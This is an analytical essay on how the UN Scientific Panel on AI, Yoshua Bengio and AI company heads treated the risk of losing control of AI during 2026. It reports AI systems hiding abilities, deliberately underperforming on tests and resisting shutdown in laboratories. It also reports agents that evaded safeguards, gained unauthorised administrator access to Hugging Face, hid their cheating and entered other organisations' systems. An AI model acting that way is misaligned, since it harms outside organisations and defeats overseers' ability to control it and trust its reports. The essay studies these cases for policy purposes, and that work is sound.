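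The other members come from many fields. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a Slovak news report, mentions machine learning, cybersecurity, public health, child development and human rights. The United Nations' *Panel Members* sorts their backgrounds into core technical AI, "applied AI, safety and infrastructure", and policy, ethics and impact. Safety shares a heading with two much larger fields, so the number of members who work on it can't be counted from these groups. Any count would also depend on how safety is defined, since someone who checks medical AI for errors works on safety too.

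Bengio is the only member of the Panel who had earlier warned UN bodies about extinction or loss of control. Zeng Yi, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn had also given such warnings, but they are not members.

### What the members wrote about control

The Panel's members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Ressa told reporters that they wrote the report in about a month and a half.

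The panel did not define loss of control in its report. It addressed the subject most directly in a section on AI agents, where it wrote that the risk of losing control of such agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. The panel thought current oversight could not cope with AI that hides its abilities, pretends to share its developers' aims or recognises when someone is testing it.

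The Panel cited no study for that passage. Elsewhere in the report, it relied on a few papers by other researchers. Park and colleagues (2024) surveyed examples of deception by AI. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated, and Van der Weij and colleagues (2025) showed that models can deliberately do badly on tests. In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues (2015) examined how to build AI that lets people correct it.

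The UN's climate panel rates its main findings with fixed terms such as "very likely" or "high confidence". The AI Panel has no such scale, so readers have to judge its confidence from the wording.

| Subject | What the members wrote | Evidence they cited | How firmly they put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | There are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI | Soares and colleagues | As a fact: the methods "are lacking" |
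| Deception | AI systems mislead people about their knowledge, plans or abilities | Park and colleagues | "Increasingly observed in practice" |
| Hidden abilities | Models may recognise a test and lower their scores | Needham and colleagues; Van der Weij and colleagues | As a possibility: models "may" or "could" |
| Resistance to shutdown | AI has broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down | Park and colleagues | As a fact, but in laboratories |
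| Pace | Progress has not slowed | Measurements by Epoch AI and METR | Unevenly: "accelerating" in one place, "potentially accelerating" in another |

The panel's members relied on their oldest evidence for their firmest claim, that nobody had solved the problem of controlling AI by 2026. That evidence, a paper from 2015, shows that researchers recognised the problem early, but it can't show that the problem was still unsolved 11 years later. The claim is still probably right, because any company with a reliable method would have good reason to announce it, and the members describe several ways in which current safety tests can fail.

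The members' evidence on shutdown is also weaker than it needed to be, because researchers had tested shutdown behavior directly after Park and colleagues wrote their survey. The members did not state how often the systems resisted or what the testers had told them to do. Both matter because a model that resists once in a hundred runs, after an order to finish its task at all costs, is less worrying than one that resists routinely.

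Near the end, the members listed examples of subjects on which they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and its use by terrorists to make biological weapons. They did not list loss of control, even though economists have far more data on jobs than anyone has on uncontrollable AI. It is easier to be sure that a safety method is missing than to predict what will happen without it, and the members made no such prediction.

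### How fast they think AI is improving

The Panel's members gave more figures for the pace of AI progress than for any of the dangers of losing control. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The best score on a test of advanced science questions rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent.

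Two research groups supplied the broader trends. The most capable models' scores on Epoch AI's index of about 40 tests have risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 before. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and the length of task that AI can complete doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards.

The members themselves pointed out that high test scores can exaggerate what AI can do. A model may have seen the answers during training, and many tests are now too easy to distinguish a very good model from a better one. Test scores also do not measure whether people can control a system.

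According to the United Nations report, developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, as each generation of AI helps to produce the next. The panel's members thought faster progress would make a loss of control more likely, because systems that might eventually outsmart people are harder to control.

They also cited a test in which AI agents did better than human researchers on AI engineering tasks lasting up to two hours, but had less success on eight-hour tasks. The members called such results "a floor, not a ceiling", because AI had improved since they were collected. But writing code is only part of research, and the 75 per cent figure does not measure how much faster the work goes.

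In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues object that the Panel criticises companies for testing their own products but relies on evidence from developers or groups close to them. One example they give is the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete. The objection is stronger for the 75 per cent figure, which only the companies can check, than for METR's measurements, because METR does not sell AI models.

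### How much room control gets in the report

The members organised their findings into seven domains, and the phrase "loss of control" appears in only one of them.

| Domain | Main concern | What the members wrote there about control |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | AI that acts by itself, and tests that lag behind | Models are learning to detect tests |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Benefits that depend on local conditions | Nothing |
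| The economy | Who gains and who loses | Nothing |
| Security, systems and the environment | Cyberattacks, AI that departs from human aims, energy and water | Loss of control is a prominent risk, with bias, deception and flattery |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Persuasion, surveillance and false content | Nothing |
| Culture, individual flourishing and child safety | Neglected languages, abuse images and chatbot companions | Nothing |
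| Governance and reliability | Decisions that cannot wait for full evidence | Methods for keeping control "remain underdeveloped" |

The phrase "loss of control" appears five times in the text but never in the executive summary. The summary does have a few sentences on the subject, covering the lack of reliable methods, the absence of any guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and the laboratory evidence on shutdown.

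There are boxed case studies on other dangers, but none on loss of control. One describes a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after a chatbot companion encouraged him to "come home" to it. Another covers deepfakes in elections. The longest, on AI that finds flaws in software, takes up most of two pages.

The members may have had good reason for this balance. The evidence for the other dangers included deaths, court cases and annulled elections, but in July the evidence for loss of control came mainly from laboratory tests. Bengio has also said that most of his colleagues on the Panel were more worried about current harms.

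Bengio's influence is easier to find in the references. The Panel's members cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, seven times. They credit it for the term "evidence dilemma", which describes how governments may have to act before the evidence is clear. They use its wording and name it as the source, so this passes two of the four checks for influence more clearly than almost anything states have written. But Bengio also co-chairs the Panel, and no government had to agree to the phrase.

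### What Bengio and Ressa added at the launch

In the United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio warned that science cannot guarantee against catastrophic harm from AI. This went further than the report, in which the panel's members wrote only that there were no guarantees that AI agents would follow instructions. An agent can break an instruction without causing a catastrophe, for example by deleting a file it was told to keep.

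The members did write, in the same part of the summary, that the gap between AI's abilities and people's methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They gave the example of criminals and other private actors using AI maliciously. Bengio combined the two points and added harm that AI causes by itself, which is a reasonable inference but his, not the panel's.

Bengio's statement is also less of a forecast than it sounds, because he gave no probability and scientists can't guarantee that a new virus won't kill millions next year either. It matters more if developers should have to prove that their products are safe, as makers of medicines and aircraft do. The members used those two industries as models for independent testing.

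Ressa's statement in the same release referred to risks "to our species", which is closer to a warning of extinction than anything Bengio said there. At the launch, her three main points were that progress is accelerating, power is concentrating, and "control is not guaranteed". According to the UN's automatic transcript, which contains errors, she then said that what keeps her up at night is false information. She had seen lies spread online in the Philippines and thought generative AI would make them faster, cheaper and more personal.

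The members wrote in one place that measurements show AI's abilities accelerating, but in another only that progress was "potentially accelerating". Bengio said there was no evidence that AI had reached a plateau, but that companies could "hit a wall" as soon as the next month. People at some companies thought AI might start to improve itself rapidly within 18 months to two years. Bengio called himself agnostic about this but thought it plausible enough to warn governments that they were not ready.

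Most of the ten reporters who asked questions wanted to know about inequality, jobs, journalism or why the Panel made no recommendations. Only the AFP reporter mentioned the end of humanity, as an example of a warning the Panel might give.

### From the report to the Geneva Dialogue

Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups then met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN News (2026) said their task was to work out how to regulate a technology that changes faster than the rules meant to contain it. The UN expected more than 30 Panel members to attend.

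Ressa promised too much when she told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", where states would take part. States had already put off any common understandings until 2027, so the July meeting could end in a summary by the Dialogue's two co-chairs but not in commitments. Even if that summary mentions loss of control, it records the co-chairs' view of the discussion and does not bind any government.

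Governments seem to have wanted to discuss the AI divide, concentrated power and sovereignty. Bengio recalled in the United Nations briefing that states had asked many questions about these subjects when he and Ressa met the General Assembly on 19 June. He was answering a question about India's position in AI, so he may have left out other subjects. But the Dialogue's agenda, which states had fixed a year earlier, had a similar emphasis and did not name loss of control.

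The Panel's members wrote that they would take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and were ready for "new tasks as set by Member States". A group of states could still request a full study of loss of control, without first agreeing on how to respond to its findings.

### The September brief

The Panel returned to the subject without such a request on 21 September, when it published its first thematic brief, on how AI agents hacked the online platform Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI had set up. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They got round the test's safeguards, coordinated through an internal software tool not designed for that purpose, and gained internet and administrator access without permission. Some hid their attempts to cheat, and some chose to "sacrifice"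 themselves for the group's benefit.

Bengio said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal they did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. "This summer, all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory," he said. The experts wrote that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", because future AI agents may understand the safeguards and plan around them.

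This is much better evidence than the members had in July, because the outside company was real and nobody had designed the test to find out whether agents would attack one. It also answers the common complaint that researchers in laboratory studies push the AI into misbehaving.

The incident probably counts as a loss of control under the European Union's code of practice. It probably doesn't meet the stricter definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, because OpenAI moved to contain the agents in July, according to its own incident report. The experts concluded only that the incident gives no assurance that people can keep more capable agents under control.

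On the same day, several members criticized apocalyptic language. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, had claimed that the people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity by 2030. Joëlle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa, who had written of risks to "our species" less than three months before, complained that people treated AI risk either as the end of everything or as unimportant.

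Without dismissing the fear, Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can "plausibly extrapolate", and said experts still disagree about the extrapolations. By that standard, the hack is known and human extinction is an extrapolation from it. So the brief and the appeal for calm are compatible, although Barral's employer builds frontier AI and has an interest in keeping people calm.

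### Whether consensus weakens the science

Ressa called the July report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they "build toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim. The most disputed findings needed the most evidence and negotiation.

This makes the warning about control more credible to a government, because people with little previous interest in the subject accepted it. It also makes the report a poor guide to how bad things could get. The report leaves out extinction, but that shows only that members did not agree to include it, not that they rejected the possibility.

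Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", which somewhat overstates the agreement, since the members declared only a "broad consensus". Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel is supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus but has played down the disagreement. They are right, at least about loss of control. Bengio told reporters that some researchers expect a plateau and others rapid acceleration. Governments would have learned more from the report if the members had explained how their own views differed on this.

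Tony Oweke, who negotiated for developing countries, writes in a Council on Foreign Relations article that governments need science that takes account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Bengio wants to keep science and politics separate. He told reporters that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences, and cited the political disputes over the climate panel's summaries. If the Panel recommended policies, he said, its work "would become very politicized".

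McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that anyone can separate them so cleanly, because deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is a political choice. His own concern is that the Panel encourages poorer countries to adopt AI and so to depend on the companies whose power it criticises. But his argument about political choice also applies to loss of control, because the Panel's members could not determine by measurement how many pages it deserved.

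*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems, which makes it harder to hold them responsible. This is a fair criticism of phrases such as "AI-initiated deception", because a company chose how to train the system that deceives. Bengio had made much the same point at the launch, when he said AI was not "some God-given thing" and that people develop it under rules they can change. Mentioning developers in the definition might have made it clearer who should act on the findings about control, and would not have weakened those findings.

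### The dispute over members' ties

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, a Byline Times investigation by Ahmed (25 September 2026), alleges that the Panel has close ties to donors who helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This is awkward for Guterres, who had introduced the Panel as "fully independent".

A conflict of interest does not prove that anyone changed a finding, and it is unclear which way such ties would bias the Panel. Someone with a stake in an AI company might want the Panel to play down loss of control to avoid strict rules, or to emphasise it because strict rules can burden smaller rivals. The July report contains several passages that the companies must have disliked. The members wrote that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", and that even the makers of closed models do not do enough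 to prevent misuse.

As a safeguard, Panel members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. But this promise does not cover past grants or investments. Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose their interests, yet Tucker and colleagues point out that the report contains no such disclosures. The report names four donors to the Panel's work, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without giving amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues, who wrote two months before Ahmed, add that this is "not evidence of capture".

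The gap dates from the 2025 negotiations. Oweke explains for the Council on Foreign Relations that in the climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest. The drafters of resolution 79/325 dropped the AI Panel's plenary, and governments could not agree on detailed rules of procedure, so the Panel has no outside body to oversee its members' interests.

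In May 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had suggested the stricter option of a core committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. That would have ruled out Barral and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who works for Microsoft. The Panel would also have lost people with inside knowledge of how companies build and test AI, which matters because the companies hold most of the evidence on this subject. Publishing every member's declaration and every donor's contribution would be simpler, and the Panel could do it without waiting for governments to agree.

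## What changed when Bengio and company heads briefed the Council in September 2026?

On 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council that people could lose control of AI. Earlier briefers had raised the subject alongside many others, but this time it was a main reason for the meeting. By then, AI agents had also broken into the computers of real organisations. Britain's foreign secretary said the company heads were right. The United States rejected any new global rules, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

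### Why France called the meeting

France held the Council's presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the session. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Barrot (2026) gives that summer's incidents as his reason in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had also entered another company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot adds that governments know only about the incidents reported to them, and that it would be naive to assume there were no others.

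On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached non-public files, The Indian Express reported. The site held statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, a Polish news report.

A year earlier, Bengio had used deepfakes and chatbots' errors to persuade the Council that scientists cannot make AI reliable. In September 2026, he could point to agents that had attacked real companies against their instructions. These attacks are good evidence that developers can lose control of their agents for several days, but they do not show that people could lose control permanently or that mass death would follow.

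France also had to explain why this was the Council's business, which Brazil and Russia had doubted in 2023. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in computing, biology and chemistry that they could use for peaceful or harmful purposes. This argument about misuse suits a body that already deals with terrorists and weapons of mass destruction. It also gave members who did not believe in loss of control a reason to take part.

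The Council's rules let it invite briefers but not compel them, though Barrot writes that he decided to "convoquer" (French for "invite" or "summon") the company heads. Bengio and Altman spoke in the chamber, while Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, appeared on a screen.

### Bengio on the race between companies

In his published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide the cheating. He said these acts would be crimes if a human had committed them. He acknowledged that many people suspected the companies of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products, but said many independent experts had confirmed what the agents did.

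Several news reports quoted Bengio's line that the dangers are "real and imminent". They left out his next sentence, in which he said the future remained uncertain and debated but the risks were extraordinarily severe. He did not mention extinction or say when AI might surpass people, although in 2025 he had told the Council it might take five to ten years.

Bengio then said that the companies admit their products could cause a catastrophe and have no convincing way to prevent it, but keep building more powerful systems because they claim to be locked in a race. He told governments not to accept this excuse, saying the race was "not a law of nature" but the result of the companies' own choices. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, adding that governments should not count on them to do so.

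The company heads gave him some support by indicating that a company can choose to slow down. Altman told the same meeting that OpenAI had already slowed its development voluntarily because of safety concerns, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic would slow down as much as it needed to make each release safe.

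But pausing for a few weeks does not show that a company could stay behind its rivals for years. It might lose customers and staff to them, and its caution would achieve little if they released the same technology anyway.

Governments are also pushing the companies to race. The day before the meeting, President Trump told the General Assembly that whoever wins the contest for AI "wins", and promised to keep the United States ahead of China, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Bengio was right that people could end the race, but he blamed the companies too much when he first described it. Later in the speech, he more fairly accused "a handful of companies and countries" of taking reckless risks.

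If competition prevents the companies from slowing down, only a rule that binds all of them would let them do so. Governments would also need a rule if the companies were free to slow down but didn't, so the dispute has limited bearing on policy. Bengio and the company heads all wanted governments to act, but he wanted much stricter rules than they proposed.

### Licences, insurance and proof of safety

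Bengio asked states to agree that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. He wanted governments to license frontier AI, as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear power, and to make companies carry liability insurance. Developers would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to deploy. They would have to monitor their systems and report every security incident, using a definition that all countries shared.

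A company planning a new model might have to show a regulator how it would train and contain the model, and how its smaller models had behaved. Training could not begin until the experts were satisfied, and the company would need their approval again before selling the finished product.

Approval before training is the most demanding part of the plan. The attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for it, because a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have taken effect too late to prevent the attack. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal evaluation. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by them over five days.

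Nobody can inspect a model that doesn't exist yet, so the experts would have to judge it from the company's plans and from older models, and a new model may have abilities that its developers did not expect. The Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board had already concluded that nobody can prove to another country how even a finished frontier system will behave. If regulators insisted on proof, they might have to refuse every application for the most capable systems. Bengio might accept that for the sake of safety until the science improves. He told the Council he was confident that researchers could create AI that "demonstrably remains under our control", and said he was working on it.

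Insurance would help with smaller accidents. An insurer that had to pay for an attack like the one on Hugging Face would want to know how a developer contained its agents, and would charge a careless company more. But no insurer could pay for millions of deaths. Nuclear power, one of Bengio's examples, has the same problem, and many countries cap what a plant's operator must pay after an accident. So licensing would have to prevent the catastrophes that worried him most.

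Bengio did not say who would issue the licences. National authorities already license medicines and nuclear reactors, so governments could adopt most of his plan without creating a world regulator. The general ban on dangerous systems would require cooperation, because a ban in one country would not stop a developer in another. In 2025 he had asked the Council for red lines and for technology to verify agreements. He used neither term this time, though his ban amounts to a red line, and rival states would want a way to verify it.

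Bengio also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which may not recommend policy. He was free to give his own opinion and did not mention the Panel in his speech, but Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, identified him as the Panel's co-chair. A delegate might not have distinguished his views from the Panel's, and a government that dislikes licensing could now use his speech to question the Panel's neutrality.

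### What Amodei and Altman wanted

Amodei based his argument on the speed of progress. He said that four years earlier Claude could barely write a line of code or solve a simple school maths problem, but that it now wrote most of Anthropic's code and solved famous unsolved problems in mathematics. He thought that if the trend continued for another year or two, possibly less, it would produce what he calls a "country of geniuses" in data centres, meaning a huge number of AI systems that each match a leading expert.

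Mathematicians can check a proof, but delegates could not check his claim about how much code Claude writes. Neither achievement shows whether people can control such a system, but they suggest that governments have little time to deal with control if it is a problem.

Amodei named two dangers, misuse and loss of control. His example of misuse was terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He said both were serious enough for the Security Council and should not be left to ministries of the economy or technology. He said AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly.

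His fellow co-founder Jack Clark had been more cautious in 2023, when he asked the Council for better testing without mentioning any danger to humanity. Amodei repeated the request for testing and made three suggestions:

- narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons
- methods of evaluating AI that keep up with its development
- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control

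A 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons, however they are made. A ban on using AI to make them would add little unless it also gave AI developers duties, such as testing their models for dangerous knowledge of biology. It could still be a useful start, since no government publicly defends such weapons.

Shared tests would be more useful for loss of control. Amodei's proposal is easier to accept than Bengio's, but also weaker, because a failed test would not automatically stop a release. Amodei's promise to slow down concerned the safety of what Anthropic releases, but Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' systems during tests. A global standard would therefore have to make the tests themselves safe.

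Altman described two ways things could go wrong. In one, "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). In the other, a person, company or country would use the most powerful models to force its view of the world on everyone else. He said increasingly independent AI systems could move faster than institutions and make decisions that people no longer understood. He also said some warnings from people who build AI sound like "the plot of bad science-fiction movies", but he did not use this as a reason to ignore the risks.

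He said the most important decisions about AI could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks as systems grow*. He wanted governments accountable to their people to shape common standards on AI capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting. He reminded the Council that rival countries had cooperated before when facing a powerful new technology.

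"Standards" could mean anything from a shared form for reporting accidents to a legal limit on what a company may build. Altman could support a shared form without giving up any control over OpenAI's products, whereas Bengio's plan would let someone outside the company stop it from training a model.

Company heads rarely tell governments that their own products might endanger humanity, so a delegate could reasonably think they mean it. But their warning is weak evidence of the danger, because it also makes the products sound powerful, which helps sell them. The records of what the agents did in July are better evidence, particularly where outside experts have examined them.

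### Delangue's warning against fear

Delangue had the most direct experience of an attack by AI agents, but he was the least alarmed. He said Hugging Face was the first company to disclose such an attack publicly, and that he had learned three lessons from it.

The first was that the world needs more transparency, with stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. The second was that the "biggest risk" is the unequal distribution of powerful AI, rather than powerful AI itself. He said unequal distribution could favour attackers over defenders and leave a few companies and countries far ahead of the rest, so he valued open-source models. The third was that people describing the attack had needlessly frightened the public by treating AI as human or using images from science fiction. He thought fear was a poor guide to decisions about such an important technology.

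Hugging Face had also used AI to defend itself. Delangue told the Council that it relied on a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. This is a problem with safeguards, since a model that refuses to discuss cyberattacks may be of little use to people trying to stop one. But attackers can use a less restricted model too. One successful defence does not show that defenders will keep up as agents improve, and by Hugging Face's own count, the agents were active for five days.

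Delangue's company also has a business interest in developers sharing open models. His briefing was close to the one Yann LeCun gave in 2024, when LeCun asked governments not to hinder such models, but it was harder to reconcile with Bengio's. Bengio wanted companies that host or develop frontier systems to prove that those systems are not dangerous. If "host" includes offering a model for download, Hugging Face might have to prove this for models other people had built.

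| Briefer | What could go wrong | Main evidence | What states should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Catastrophic misuse, concentrated power, loss of control | The summer's cyberattacks | License frontier AI, require insurance and proof of safety, share incident reports |
| Amodei | Biological weapons, loss of control | The speed of AI's progress | Agree narrow bans, better evaluations and common tests |
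| Altman | Loss of control, domination by a few | AI's growing ability and independence | Set common standards, including for incident reports |
| Delangue | Powerful AI in too few hands | The attack on his own company | Strengthen disclosure and support open models |

Bengio, Altman and Delangue all wanted better reporting of incidents. Such reporting is one of the easier things for states to agree on, because it does not stop anyone from building anything. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents around the same time, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The briefers can't take credit for the deal, because the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said before the meeting that the two countries were discussing a way to notify each other.

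### Why the United States refused

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, again spoke for the United States. In 2025 he had called existential risk an ideological fixation. This time he acknowledged that AI was advancing quickly, but said this was no reason to pause it or to "constrain it with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He also warned against letting international dialogue drift towards global governance.

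He reported that the US government was working with the leading AI companies to test new models, had set up centres to coordinate fixes for software flaws, and had clarified how existing laws apply to harmful uses of AI. He told the other governments to regulate for their own people, as America's elected representatives would for Americans.

Kratsios also said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." Clark had said something similar in 2023, but as a reason for governments to develop tests. Kratsios wanted the Council and bodies like it to share good practice so that each country could build its own expertise. His argument could also imply that the companies should not build ever more powerful versions of technology they do not understand, which is close to Bengio's position.

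National rules would meet part of what Bengio called for, because his licences do not require a global regulator. But Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific laws, so his administration was not offering domestic licences as an alternative. National rules also cannot deal with AI agents that cross borders. Australia could not have protected its website by regulating Australian developers, because the agent belonged to an American company.

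Trump had made the discussion more confusing the day before by asking everyone to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", because "artificial" made it "sound fake". Kratsios used the new term in the Council. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a kind of AI that does not yet exist. If diplomats adopt Trump's usage, a resolution on controlling superintelligence could apply to the chatbots people already use, or a government could claim that the world has had superintelligence for years without losing control of it.

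### What China and the others said

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported international cooperation but spent much of his speech on inequality and American power. He said AI should not become a "rich people's game" and accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead. He also rejected exclusive groups of countries that pressure others to avoid Chinese technology, saying such groups would divide the world into incompatible technical systems and endanger global security.

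Fu called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Like Bengio, he wanted the technology giants to accept legal regulation and public oversight, though his examples of their duties included fighting misinformation and hate speech. China had spoken more directly about loss of control in 2023, when its ambassador said humankind must be able to press a pause button. Fu's support for open-source AI was closer to the position of Delangue, who had just told the Council that a Chinese model helped save his company.

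Britain gave the company heads their clearest endorsement. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said they were telling governments that companies could not be left to prevent a disaster alone. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said. According to Xinhua, he wanted governments to make sure AI is safe, companies are open about what they do, and countries are better prepared for accidents.

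Governments rarely credit briefers so openly. But Miliband promised to pursue a single set of global standards in the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, rather than in the Security Council. The G20 includes the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, but excludes most UN members. A warning given at the UN may therefore have more effect on a text written elsewhere than on one written at the UN.

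Barrot compared AI with HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and with the beginning of the atomic age. He said AI's abilities should grow no faster than people's capacity to understand, assess and control them, and asked states to write common rules within the UN. Bengio wanted something similar, but France had invited him, so the French government probably held this view already.

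Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that human control over AI came first. But he said each country should decide for itself what that control means, and that governments should conduct any international talks by consensus. Such talks would give Russia a veto and leave researchers and companies with no formal say.

Liberia, one of the Council's ten elected members, wanted governments to act soon. Its ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, warned that today's hesitation must not become "tomorrow's catastrophe", according to Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*. The newspaper quotes him in a passage on AI weapons, so he may have meant war more than uncontrollable AI.

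When world leaders elsewhere at the UN talked about control that week, they often meant control of weapons. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield. Kentaro Toyama, a professor at the University of Michigan, told Borenstein and Peltz that a Russian drone had apparently chosen its own target in August and killed three Ukrainians. If he is right, machines are already making the decisions that Stuart Russell warned about in 2015. Even so, the operators may not have lost control of the drone, since it may have done what they launched it to do.

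The meeting produced no international agreement and no common limit on the speed of AI development, RMF24 reported. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group told Borenstein and Peltz that the U.N. "is not in the driver's seat" on AI, but that nobody had excluded it yet.

### From Türk's red lines to the November vote

Some UN officials had adopted stronger language before the Council met. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for red lines on AI on 7 September. The briefing cannot have influenced him because it came later, but researchers may have, since they had been campaigning for red lines for a year.

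A few days before the Assembly's session opened, Secretary-General Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats". In 2023 he had mostly attributed the existential warning to the people who build AI, but this time he made it himself, specifically about loss of control. He used "existential" loosely, though, because inequality is very unlikely to end humanity.

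AI had become a common subject at the UN. In the Assembly's general debate, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned it, up from five delegations four years earlier. Many of the 128 raised concerns other than catastrophe, such as fair access and accountability.

In October, about 400 scientists signed a letter. LeCun, who had told the Council in 2024 that there was no evidence of an existential risk, dissented from it, so the best-known researchers still disagreed after the summer's incidents.

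At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked for a risk framework within a year. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to that deadline. He had also wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, but states missed that target in November.

The Security Council returned to AI on 24 November, at a meeting about how drones, AI and disinformation are changing war. Guterres told members that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). He had used almost the same words in September. The subject was more familiar to the Council, and states had been negotiating on it for years.

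In the same week, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, approved Russia's draft resolution supporting the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The vote was 79 to 57, so fewer than half of the UN's 193 members voted for the draft. Reports differ on whether the vote took place on 24 or 25 November and whether 42 or 47 states abstained.

The United States and the European Union both objected to Russia's draft, but probably for different reasons. The United States had opposed the Panel's membership in February, whereas the EU had supported an independent panel. A government could therefore vote against the draft without rejecting the Panel or its warnings about control. A government that voted for it may have wanted a UN body with a seat for every country, and did not necessarily agree with what the scientists wrote.

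Committee approval does not make a draft a resolution of the Assembly. The full Assembly was due to vote on it in December.

Barrot describes the September meeting as the first stage of a long but "irreversible" international effort to regulate AI. That is too confident, because the United States had already reversed its position on international AI norms between 2024 and 2025.
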